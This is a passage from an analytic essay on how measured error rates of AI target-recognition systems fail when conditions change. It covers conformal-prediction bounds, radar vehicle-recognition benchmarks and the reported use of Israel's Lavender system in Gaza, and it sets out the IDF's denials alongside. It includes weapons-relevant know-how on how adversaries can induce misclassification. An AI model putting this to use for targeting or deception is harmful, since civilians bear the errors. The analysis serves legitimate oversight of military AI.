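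The guarantee still requires that buses at the port resemble those in the sample and that someone has thought to define the group. If nobody has labelled ambulances with roof equipment as a group, the guarantee does not limit the error rate for them.

### How far a bound moves when the mix changes

The total variation distance between two mixes measures exactly how much a change from one to the other can weaken a bound. It is the largest possible difference between an event's probabilities under the two mixes. If crane lorries make up 0.5% of the objects in the desert and 10% at the port, and the other objects are in the same proportions to one another in both places, the distance is 9.5 percentage points.

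One such event is "the network gets this object wrong". Its probability can therefore change by no more than the total variation distance. If the tested error rate is at most δ, and the new mix is within ε of the tested one, then

error rate in the new mix ≤ δ + ε

A bound of 1% becomes 6% if the mix may have shifted by 5%. The true error rate can come close to that. If one object in 20 at the port belongs to a new type that the network always mistakes for a target, and the error rate on everything else is still 1%, the total is 5.95%. For the crane lorries, the bound is 0.5% + 9.5%, or 10%, which is exactly the rate the munition would have at the port.

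Cutting the tested error rate from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many error-free trials, but with a 5% shift, the formula's final bound falls only from 6% to 5.1%. The money would probably be better spent on finding out what is at the port.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that the coverage conformal prediction loses is at most a weighted sum of total variation distances between the held-out cases and the new one. A maker can therefore give less weight to held-out pictures from places or seasons unlike those where the weapon will be used, if someone can judge in advance which pictures those are.

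*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate the distance ε without knowing the probability of each input under both mixes, and nobody knows those probabilities for pictures of streets. The distance can also be enormous when the change in the pictures is harmless. If a new lens makes every picture slightly darker, an observer could tell every new picture from every old one. The total variation distance is then 100%, and the bound on the error rate is a useless 101%, even if the network works as well as before.

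Recent work tries to measure only the part of the shift that affects coverage. A conformal prediction is wrong only when a single number, the result in step 2, is above a cut-off. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares how often that number falls below each possible cut-off and ignores every other difference between the mixes. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example where the loss of coverage allowed by total variation approaches 2, or 200 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the same example allows a prediction interval with guaranteed coverage of 90% in large samples. But the result in step 2 depends on the true label, so measuring this distance directly at the port requires knowing what the vehicles there really are.

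*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* instead uses unlabelled data to estimate the loss. An army could collect such data much more easily, for example by sending a reconnaissance drone over the port.

### Correcting for a shift

If the maker knows how the mix has changed, it can correct the guarantee as well as loosen it. Tibshirani and colleagues do this by weighting each held-out case by the share of such cases in the new setting divided by their share in the old one. Crane lorries rise from 0.5% to 10% of the mix, so each would get a weight of 20, and every other case would get about 0.9. Step 4 then uses the weighted results.

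They tested the idea on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, repeating the experiment on 5,000 random splits of the data with a target of 90% coverage.

| Setting | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

The shift nearly doubled the error rate, from 9.8% to 17.8%, and the weights reversed the increase. To estimate the weights, Tibshirani and colleagues trained a second model to distinguish old cases from new ones, which requires no labels. If this model estimates that a case is three times as likely to be new as old, that case gets three times the weight of one that is equally likely to be either.

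Weighting reduces the effective sample size, because a few cases come to dominate. By the usual formula, 1,000 held-out pictures with five crane lorries among them are equivalent to about 355 unweighted ones. When a new picture has a weight of 20, a sample of 1,000 is too small for a 1% error rate, so the method puts every label in the set and the munition does not fire. Avoiding this takes about 2,000 held-out pictures.

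The correction also depends on three things being true:

- The weights are right. The wing data had five measurements per case, and even there one way of estimating the weights gave an infinite one in about 2% of cases until the researchers capped it. A small grey picture has 10,000 pixels.
- Everything in the new setting could also have turned up in the old one. No weight can make up for a type of vehicle with no examples in the held-out sample.
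- The same input still has the same probability of each label. A vehicle that was always a target in the desert can't be a civilian's at the port.

Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the first difficulty. If only a simple underlying factor has changed, such as terrain or time of day, the maker can weight cases by that factor instead of by the pixels. An army can estimate what share of its missions will be at dusk, but it must also assume that dusk at the port looks like dusk on the range.

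### The term that needs labels

Computer scientists have a more general bound, which covers changes in what the inputs mean as well as in how common they are. Ben-David et al. (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, relate a classifier's error in a new setting to its error in the old one:

new error ≤ old error + d/2 + c

The middle term, d, measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings. Two classifiers of the same design may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and d is twice the largest such difference for any pair. Unlabelled pictures are enough to estimate it. The last term, c, is the lowest total error across the old and new settings that any single classifier of that design could achieve, so it is small if one network could do well in both.

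Suppose that every vehicle of a certain army model in the desert carries a radar, and that these vehicles are 10% of the objects there. They are also 10% of the objects at the port, but civilian hauliers have bought half of them as surplus. The pictures look the same in both places, so d is zero, but no network can tell the hauliers' vehicles from the army's. The best a network can do is to call them all radars, which is right in the desert but wrong for the hauliers' vehicles, which are 5% of the objects at the port. The hauliers would be the victims of these errors. So c is 5%, and a tested error rate of 1% becomes a bound of 6%.

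More unlabelled reconnaissance would not reveal this change; someone has to find out who is driving the vehicles. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a related bound with separate terms for total variation and for this change, which it calls "posterior drift". The posterior drift term also depends on the true labelling rule in both settings.

This limits the bound's use to a weapons reviewer. If people can establish the true identity of 300 objects at the port, they can test the recogniser on those objects directly and don't need a bound based on the desert. Without those identities, they lack a number needed to calculate the bound. The bound still helps explain why a transferred error rate can fail, and it shows that a small d does not prove safety.

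### Worst cases over a stated set of shifts

A maker can state which shifts the bound covers and set it for the worst of them, instead of estimating the shift. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes guarantees of this type, which must hold, within a tolerance, for every reweighting in a family the designer chooses. Separate guarantees for buses and lorries are a special case.

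One simple version limits how much more common any situation can be in the new setting than in the test. If the limit is three times, errors can be at most three times as common too, so a 1% error rate in the test becomes at most 3%. The error rate the maker can promise therefore depends on the limit the maker assumes.

| Assumption about the new setting | Error rate, if 1% in the test | What someone has to check |
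|---|---|---|
| The same mix | 1% | Everything about the mix |
| Within 5% in total variation | 6% | Probabilities of whole pictures |
| Nothing more than three times as common | 3% | The largest increase in any situation |
| New proportions of known vehicle types, each with its own 1% bound | 1% | That each type looks the same, and that there are no new types |

The last row is probably the most useful to a commander, because people can see and count vehicle types. The limit of three times is also easy to state, but it has to hold for every kind of situation, including kinds nobody has named. Crane lorries are 20 times as common at the port as in the desert, so the bound would not apply there. Whoever sent the munition would need to know about the lorries to realise this.

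A bound of this kind at least makes the assumption explicit, so a lawyer can find it. For example, the bound might be "at most 3%, provided that no type of vehicle is more than three times as common as in the trials". An intelligence officer could show before the launch that this condition is false.

### When an enemy chooses the shift

All of this mathematics takes the new mix as given, but in war the enemy can choose part of it. A network with a tested error rate of 1% still gets some objects wrong, and an enemy who finds out which ones can supply more of them. If he controls one encounter in 20, he can make the network fail in all of those, and the cautious upper bound of 6% becomes a realistic forecast. If he controls half of the encounters, the error rate is about 50%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* acknowledges that nobody can guarantee coverage for arbitrary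 new mixes.

Many of those failures would only waste munitions on decoys. But an adversary can also endanger civilians, deliberately or not, for example by draping camouflage nets over parked civilian lorries.

Some researchers have tried to include the opponent in the model. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives guarantees for systems whose subjects alter their inputs in response to being classified. One of its results assumes that successive alterations settle into a stable pattern, as measured by total variation. That may be reasonable for loan applicants, who all want the same thing and learn the same tricks, but an army has strong reason to keep changing its tactics once its opponent has recalibrated.

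Formal verification does not depend on how often each input occurs, because it proves that a property holds for every input in a specified set. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes it as a complete guarantee given the specified assumptions. For example, engineers might prove that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1% cannot make a system classify a particular picture of a bus as a radar vehicle. An enemy who chose the worst change within that limit would still fail to cause the error. The proof would not cover a camouflage net, which changes the pixels by much more than 1%.

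The error rate gives little protection against an enemy who knows the weapon well. The remaining protection comes from the error rate for objects the enemy cannot influence, and from limits that don't depend on recognition. For example, twenty single-use munitions can make at most twenty wrongful engagements, whatever the enemy parks beneath them, and a munition confined to an empty stretch of desert cannot hit a bus in a town.

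### Bounds that somebody can withdraw

Defenders of such bounds reasonably reply that nobody should treat one as permanent. A bound can come with stated conditions, someone can monitor whether they still hold, and the army can withdraw the bound when they don't. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written with American defence systems in mind, divides the work into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it while the system operates. Maintenance is needed because inputs may drift away from the training data. On this view, the discovery that a 1% bound fails at a container port is not an argument against using bounds.

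Some monitoring can be done without knowing what the objects really were. If the munition assigned more than one possible label to 8% of objects in the trials but does so for 25% this week, the traffic or the light has probably changed, and the army should stop relying on the bound until it knows why. This check would detect fog, new paint and many new types of vehicle, but not the hauliers' surplus lorries, because they look the same as before. It could also miss a decoy that the network confidently classifies as a radar.

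People can detect those failures only by checking what the objects really were. If the true error rate has risen from 1% to 10%, they need to check 29 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The army can collect these encounters by flying the munition over the new area without a warhead and having people identify what it would have attacked. If the army relies on real strikes instead, the first sign that the bound has failed is likely to be a wrongful engagement.

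DARPA treats the problem as open. AI Forge, a newer programme with two civilian science bodies, gives university researchers access to the largest AI models (DARPA, 2026). The challenges listed on its application site, run by GovSignals, include how to "justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change".

The reply is strongest for weapons an army uses a few at a time, over ground it can keep watching. An air-defence crew could compare each week's tracks with those in the trials and switch to manual control if they stopped matching. The reply is much weaker for twenty loitering munitions released on one afternoon. By the time anyone has identified the first wreck as a crane lorry, the other nineteen may have finished their search. Unless someone can still recall those munitions, withdrawing the bound can only prevent the next launch.

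## Radar target recognition: measured error rates when conditions change

The crane lorries and the container port are invented, but researchers have measured the same effect on real data, in studies of vehicle recognition from synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. A SAR sensor sends radar pulses at the ground as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes into an image as sharp as one from a far larger antenna. SAR works at night and through cloud, which makes it useful for finding military vehicles.

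SAR images change a lot with the radar's position. A vehicle's outline turns with the viewing angle, as in a photograph, but echoes from neighbouring surfaces also interfere and cover the image in bright and dark specks. Dudgeon (1998) notes in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* that a change of a few degrees barely alters the outline but changes the specks significantly.

### The MSTAR pictures

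Most published results come from MSTAR, a set of pictures that DARPA and the US Air Force collected in Alabama in 1995 and Florida in 1996. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, counts 17,096 target pictures in the public release. The usual test uses ten vehicle types: eight fighting vehicles, such as the T-72 tank, plus a lorry and a bulldozer.

Under the "standard operating condition", developers train on pictures taken with the radar looking down at 17° below the horizontal (the depression angle) and test on pictures taken at 15°. As *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) explains, the individual vehicles and their fittings match those in the training set. "Extended operating conditions" change something substantial between training and test:

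- the viewing angle, for example from 17° to 30° or 45°
- the variant, such as a different version of the T-72
- the configuration, such as added fuel barrels or a turned turret
- the surroundings, such as trees that hide part of the vehicle

Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, described most of these changes in conditions before the data collection was finished. The programme's goal was software that predicted a vehicle's radar image from a model of the vehicle. They warned that methods relying on measured examples could handle only the situations in the reference library. The neural networks that later dominated the benchmark also learn from measured examples.

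Those networks have scored about 99% under the standard condition for several years. We can learn little from this score, partly because the angle changes by only two degrees between training and testing and the vehicles are the same. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) adds that training and test pictures share their backgrounds, and that all the test pictures are public, so developers can keep adjusting a method until it does well on them.

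The extended tests used few vehicles. Wise and colleagues count only four individual vehicles at 30° or steeper, excluding a reference object made of simple shapes. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) therefore uses three vehicle types in one of its angle tests and four in the other. Guessing among three types is right a third of the time, compared with a tenth for ten types, so a score on an extended test can look good because the task is easier.

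### Recognising the ground

A network can also do well on MSTAR without recognising the vehicles. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (Belloni, Balleri and colleagues, 2017) notes that some methods classified the pictures well even when the targets were hidden. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the ground around the vehicle contributed to networks' answers. It traced the problem to ground texture and to the contrast between vehicle and ground, both of which were similar in the training and test sets. A plausible explanation is that each vehicle stood on its own patch of grass throughout the collection, but the details that could settle this are not public.

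The newest measurements are in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026). Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 MSTAR picture, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It scored 99.1% with whole pictures and 98.5% with only a 64-pixel square around the vehicle.

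So the vehicle contains enough information for a near-perfect score, but the network doesn't have to use it. A reviewer who saw only the 99.1% score could not tell which parts of the picture the network used.

### ATRNet-STAR

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset intended to replace MSTAR. The team, at China's National University of Defense Technology, used a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, at four depression angles and in two radar bands. They report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts every image twice, in two coordinate systems, and that the public release has 97,375 distinct images.

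Liu and colleagues tested ten classification methods under one standard and five extended conditions. For each condition, the table gives the accuracy of the most accurate method and of SARATR-X, a network pretrained on a large collection of radar images. Random guessing would be correct 2.5% of the time.

| What changed | Training pictures | Test pictures | SARATR-X | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
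| Nothing (standard) | Random 70% | Remaining 30% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar band | X band | Ku band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation | One setting | Three others | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Side of vehicle facing the radar | 0° to 60° | 60° to 360° | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Scene | Sandstone, bare soil | City, factory, woodland | 19.5% | 33.6% |

The networks in the lower rows were also trained on fewer pictures. The standard test allows 68,091 training pictures and the scene test only 19,584. But the smaller training sets can't explain most of the fall, because SARATR-X scored 84.6% on the polarisation test, which allows only 24,361.

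The standard score probably overstates performance. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations, and Liu and colleagues divided the pictures at random. If they assigned each picture separately, about 97% of the test pictures have at least one other picture of the same view in the training set.

### Why the new scenes were so hard

Shaya repeated the scene test with a different network, ConvNeXt, and again blanked out parts of the pictures, this time with an 80-pixel square. Each row of the table is for a separately trained network.

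| Part of the picture left in | Held-out pictures from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Everything except the square | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Removing the surroundings raised accuracy in new scenes by eight points, so the network had learned something about the ground that misled it elsewhere. But accuracy on whole pictures was 74 points lower in the new scenes than in the old ones, and most of that drop remained without the surroundings. Liu and colleagues describe how buildings shadow the vehicles and how echoes from trees overlap them, both of which alter the part of the picture that a recogniser is supposed to use.

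The eight points are an uncertain measure of how much harm the background does, because the division into vehicle and surroundings is rough. The typical vehicle fills only about a third of the 80-pixel square, so the "vehicle" pictures still contain a lot of ground. The "surroundings" may also include some of the vehicle's shadow. At a depression angle of 15°, a lorry three metres high casts a radar shadow 11 metres long, which would reach well outside the square.

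Extra training on radar pictures has not solved the problem. SARATR-X, which had such training, was four to six points more accurate than ConvNeXt on both datasets when the vehicle was removed, so it relied more on the background. In new scenes, Shaya measured its accuracy at only 16.8%. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), on its successor, reports stability against speckle-like disturbance but acknowledges that robustness to changes of sensor, resolution or viewing geometry is not yet established.

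### Angles and missing pictures

To separate the effect of angle from that of having less data, Shaya trained networks on 14 different combinations of depression angles, always with 230 pictures of each vehicle type. Networks trained at a single angle were 83% to 89% accurate at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. In the standard MSTAR test, the training and test angles differ by 2°.

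Shaya also imitated an army's reference library, which will have pictures of most vehicles at most angles, with some gaps. He trained the network on pictures of 30 types at both 15° and 60°, and of the other ten only at 15°, then tested it at 60°. It correctly identified the ten types with pictures missing 9.0% of the time, down from 22.4% when no type had any pictures at 60°.

The network assigned 89.5% of the pictures of incomplete types to one of the 30 complete types. Shaya suggests that it had learned to associate the look of 60° pictures with those 30 types. If an army has photographed the enemy's radar vehicles from every angle but local farmers' tractors from only one, adding more pictures of radar vehicles to the library could make the munition more likely to attack a tractor.

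Average accuracy at 60° across all 40 types rises from 22% to about 54% when the 30 types are added to the library. Reporting only that average would hide the fall in accuracy on the other ten types, which is more than half.

### Would a bound have held?

In the scene test, Shaya measured the same network in old and new scenes, which allows a fair check. He held back a tenth of the training pictures, about 1,958, and the network misidentified roughly 63 of them (3.2%). From that result, a maker could state with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 4%. In the new scenes, the error rate was 77.2%, more than 19 times that bound.

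A higher confidence level would not have helped, because it allows for bad luck in drawing pictures from the old scenes, not for a change of scene. Even at 99.9999% confidence, the bound rises only to between 5% and 6%. Near-duplicates among the 1,958 held-back pictures don't explain the failure either, since the bound would be about 12% even if those pictures carried only as much information as 50 independent ones. By the earlier theory of shift, the old and new mixes must differ by at least 74 percentage points in total variation.

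Smaller changes can also push the error rate above a bound. SARATR-X's score on the standard test, which used 29,284 pictures, supports an upper bound of 3.8% on the error rate. The error rate was 10.8% when the radar band changed and 15.4% when the polarisation changed. This comparison is less controlled because Liu and colleagues trained a separate network for each test.

A classification error need not cause a wrongful engagement. Mistaking one saloon car for another counts as an error here, but it wouldn't matter for a munition set to attack radar vehicles. If the 77.2% were spread evenly over the 39 wrong labels, a munition set to attack one type would attack about 2% of the other vehicles it encountered, compared with about 0.08% in the old scenes. These rates are far lower than the overall error rates, but the increase is still 24-fold, and 2% would still exceed a bound of 0.1%. Real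 mistakes aren't spread evenly, as the experiment with the incomplete library showed, so the rate for a particular type of vehicle could be much higher than 2%.

Ten independent pictures of known vehicles in the new scenes would have been enough to detect a failure this large. The network would get three or more of them wrong less than 1% of the time if its true error rate were 4%, but almost always if it were 77.2%.

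### Naming the conditions more finely

The maker would argue that the bound covered only sandstone and bare soil, not factories. The obvious remedy is to describe the conditions in more detail and test each combination.

A test might vary five factors: depression angle, the side of the vehicle facing the radar, terrain, the vehicle's configuration and how much of it is hidden. With four levels each, these give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, or cells. Bounding the error rate at 1% in one cell requires 300 trials without an error, so testing every cell would take 307,200 trials.

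ATRNet-STAR took nearly two years to produce. If its 97,375 pictures were spread evenly over 1,024 cells, each cell would have 95, or two or three of each vehicle type. With no errors on 95 pictures, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. MSTAR would give 17 pictures per cell and a bound of about 16%, but its pictures are far from evenly spread. The tally by Wise and colleagues has 345 cells, covering 23 individual targets and 15 combinations of collection, scene and angle, and only 67 of them contain any pictures. Dudgeon had already called measuring and modeling all the variations in combination "an onerous task indeed."

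Using many bounds creates a further difficulty, because as many as 51 of 1,024 separate bounds at 95% confidence could be expected to be false. To be 95% confident that every bound holds, testers need about 988 error-free trials per cell, or roughly a million altogether. A recogniser with a true error rate of 0.1% in every cell would still fail the 300-trial test in about 266 cells.

Testers can reduce the number of trials by choosing sixteen cells that together include every pair of levels of the five factors, such as woodland with a 60° view. At 300 trials per cell, that is 4,800 trials. This works if faults come from single factors or pairs of factors. It would miss a fault that appears only when a partly hidden lorry stands in woodland and the radar beam points steeply down. ATRNet-STAR can't show how common such faults are, because each of its extended tests changes only one condition.

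The measurements help testers choose which factors need cells. An army chooses its radar's band and polarisation, so it can fix both and test only those settings. It also knows the depression angle of every picture. Shaya proposes comparing that angle with the nearest one in the library for each candidate vehicle, and referring the picture to an analyst when the gap is large. A munition could hold its fire under the same rule, so the weapon itself would enforce one of the stated conditions.

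Terrain is much harder to handle this way than depression angle, because it is recorded as a category instead of a number. The category "factory" covers very different places, and ATRNet-STAR's 31,843 distinct pictures from its factory scene are evidence about only one of them. Dividing "factory" into steelworks, warehouses and refineries would make each cell more uniform, but it would also increase the number of cells, and the next war could still be fought in a place that none of them covers, such as a shipyard.

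### Outside the public datasets

Accuracy was 96% when the training set included every scene and angle. A weapons maker could therefore object that it is unfair to test a recogniser trained on only one angle, because nobody who had pictures from four would leave out the other three. That objection is fair only for conditions the maker can collect in advance, which rules out a city that no friendly aircraft has imaged. Images of an enemy's newest vehicles are also harder to collect than images of hired buses.

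The public datasets are also small and staged. Liu and colleagues spaced the vehicles apart, left out crowded car parks, and flew mostly between eight in the evening and two in the morning, when it wasn't raining. The vehicles were civilian and nobody was trying to hide them. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists jamming and deliberate deception among the conditions a recogniser should withstand, but the tests described here included neither.

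Classified systems may do better, since they can combine several views or sensors and draw on much larger libraries, or worse, because their opponents adapt. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, gave one of the few public accounts in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

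Simpson put the program's accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence in its answers was 90%. He did not say how many trials were run, and the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles had all changed at once, so his account does not show which change caused the drop. The drop is still about as large as those in the public benchmarks. A munition programmed to attack only when its confidence reached 90% might have kept attacking despite the low accuracy.

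## Lavender: a reported 90 per cent accuracy used to approve targets

The missile-finding program was an experiment, but according to Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli army measured the accuracy of a learned system called Lavender during the war in Gaza and then relied on the result when choosing people to bomb. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it recommends people to human officers, and people decide on and carry out any strike. Stop Killer Robots describes it as a data processing system, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) classes it as decision support. The case is still relevant to autonomous weapons because it is probably the most detailed public example of an army deciding that a measured error rate was acceptable for choosing whom to kill.

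The account comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call based on testimony from six unnamed intelligence officers. They told Abraham that the Lavender system learned from data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It looks for similar characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and anyone rated above it becomes a potential target.

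*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The software has confirmed examples of militants to learn from, but none of civilians. Developers can't count false alarms directly from such data, so someone has to check the system's choices by hand.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war that began on October 7, 2023, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale, without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had picked someone. Until then the army had used Lavender only as an aid. It made the change after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that the system was correct in 90% of cases. A senior officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure it was a man. At its peak the system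 marked 37,000 people.

### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this description. In its April 2024 response to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. In a longer statement, last updated on October 19, 2026, the IDF (2024) adds that an entry can never be the sole basis for a target. It says that an analyst must examine the intelligence independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target before an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF does not mention a sample check or give an error rate in either statement.

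Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University that is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it uses prediction. In it, the head of the military's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold. He may have meant a different system, since Abraham does not quote him naming Lavender. He also stressed that people make the final decisions, as the IDF does.

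The dispute resumed in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*. Abraham and Szor (2026) say in *‘NAZA’* that they based the film on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers. The IDF replied that nobody could verify who the anonymous witnesses were or whether they had served. According to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official said that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had all worked in the first. Maariv reported that the Guardian, which produced the film, answered that its work was based on classified documents and more than 100 sources.

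The defence institute RUSI concluded in 2024 that outsiders could not fully judge the claims unless the IDF opened its systems to them. That still seems true of the sample check. Several witnesses support the broad account, but outsiders cannot look up how many names the staff checked or what they counted as a mistake.

### Which error, and whose definition

If the report is accurate, 10% of the people on the list should not have been on it. This rate differs from the imagined munition's, which counted attacks per harmless object. Gaza has roughly 2.25 million residents who are not militants, and 10% of the 37,000 people on the list is 3,700, so Lavender would have wrongly marked about 0.16% of those residents. A seller could truthfully advertise that it does not mark 99.8% of civilians. The 10% is more useful to an officer deciding whether to bomb somebody on the list, and the staff were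 right to measure it.

It is much less clear what they counted as an error. Abraham describes the sample as a test of whether people were affiliated with Hamas, but elsewhere he describes the wrong 10% as people outside its military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. The IDF's published directives allow attacks on members of an organised armed group and on people taking a direct part in hostilities. If the staff checked 300 names and accepted 270 as affiliated with Hamas, but 27 of those were police or civil defence workers whom the directives did not allow the IDF to attack, the error rate would be 10% by affiliation and 19% by the directives.

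There is some reason to suspect that the checkers used the looser definition. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, in the training data. A system trained on such people will flag others like them, and a checker using the same definition will count those results as correct. +972 Magazine later wrote that Lavender misidentified about one target in ten "even by its own lax criteria".

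The checkers could also have made the same mistakes as the system. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. An analyst who confirms a name from the same phone records may confirm the wrong man. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Checking by hand can correct bad inferences from the data, but the checker needs another source to correct errors in the data itself.

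The 10% error rate also leaves out the other people in the building. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Another gave the example of a house with one operative and ten civilians. If every house were like that, 100 strikes would kill ten wrongly marked men and 1,000 people who were never marked, and those 1,000 would die even if Lavender were perfectly accurate.

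### How far the sample reaches

Abraham gives no confidence level. If the sample was 300 people with 30 errors, a 95% interval for the error rate, calculated much like the bounds on test records, runs from about 7% to 14%. Of 37,000 people, roughly 2,600 to 5,200 would then be wrongly marked. A sample of 800 would narrow the interval to about 8% to 12%. So sampling error is a fairly small part of the uncertainty, and the choice of definition could easily matter more.

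In one respect the check was better than most of the weapons tests described earlier. The staff drew names at random from the system's output during the war, covering the population it would be used on, rather than testing it on a range or a benchmark.

The figures are for people marked, not people killed. How many of the 3,700 the army attacked depends on the human stages, which the two sides disagree about. If analysts caught nine out of ten mistakes and let every correct name through, 370 wrongly marked people would remain among 33,670, an error rate of 1.1%. If they only listened for a man's voice, they would catch almost none of the wrongly marked men, and the rate would stay near 10%. The same sample result is therefore compatible with final error rates that differ by a factor of nine. This makes the IDF's seven stages a serious reply if officers really carried them out for each person,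 but the officers say they did not do so for junior targets.

### Moving the bar

An accuracy rate measured on a sample applies only to the list the sample came from. B. said the list kept changing because, on days when they ran out of targets rated highly enough, they attacked at a lower threshold, under constant pressure from above to produce more targets. If the ratings were at all informative, the people added this way included a larger share of non-militants than those rated higher.

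Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff sampled a list of 20,000 people and the army then lowered the threshold until it had 37,000.

| Group | People marked | Wrongly marked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled list | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Added by the lower threshold | 17,000 | 5,100 | 30% |
| New list | 37,000 | 7,100 | 19% |

An officer who still assumed a 10% error rate would be wrong about the list as a whole, and badly wrong about anyone added to it. Even the figure of 3,700 is a guess, because nobody has reported which threshold applied when the staff took their sample. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) nevertheless lists "a 10% identification error margin" among Lavender's features, as if it were a fixed property of the software.

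The number of actual militants also limits how many names on a longer list can be correct. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a classified military database of 47,653 people whom Israeli intelligence considers active in the two groups' military wings. The army confirmed that the database exists, but the journalists could not verify the captured documents behind the names. If 47,653 is the true total, at least 36% of a list of 74,000 names, twice the reported peak, would be wrong however good the software was.

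The measured accuracy depends on how the army defines a Hamas operative. B. said that the army at times used a broader definition, and Lavender then began to flag police officers and civil defence personnel. Under that definition, the checkers would count many of these people as correctly identified. The measured accuracy could stay at 90% or rise while the list filled with people who posed no danger to soldiers.

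The war also changed the behaviour of the people Lavender was rating. In a 2021 book on machines of this kind, the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 listed characteristics that could raise a person's rating, including frequent changes of phone or address. He did not name Lavender, and it may not use either. But a family that flees bombing changes address, and one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. If Lavender does use such signs, civilians will have looked more like militants as the fighting went on, and an error rate measured in the second week of the war would understate the rate in the tenth week.

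### A deliberate choice or a routine

Some of the officers defended the use of the rate. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Another argued that an army at war has no time to build a case against every junior militant, so it has to accept a margin of error. These arguments have some merit, because unaided officers also make mistakes, usually at a rate nobody has measured, and a commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong can at least decide whether the attack is worth it.

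But B.'s comparison also requires the error rate of officers working without Lavender, which nobody has reported. If they would have been wrong 15% of the time, Lavender was an improvement, but if they would have been wrong 2% of the time, relying on it wrongly marked about 3,000 more people in a list of 37,000. Officers also examined far fewer people before Lavender. According to Abraham's sources, the only people the army had previously bombed in their homes were senior commanders, a few dozen names that officers could investigate individually. The automated lists made it practical to attack junior members at home on a large scale.

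Critics argue that the rate made a known share of mistakes routine. One source told Abraham that, even without knowing whether the machine was right, "you know that statistically it's fine. So you go for it." Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) reports warnings about the "routinization" of officers' decisions. Woodcock and Rehak regard the harm to civilians as built into the system. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, writes that "accuracy is not the same as restraint", because the army can make far more strikes even if each becomes more precise. He adds that as Israeli bombs became more accurate, they killed more people who were not the intended targets.

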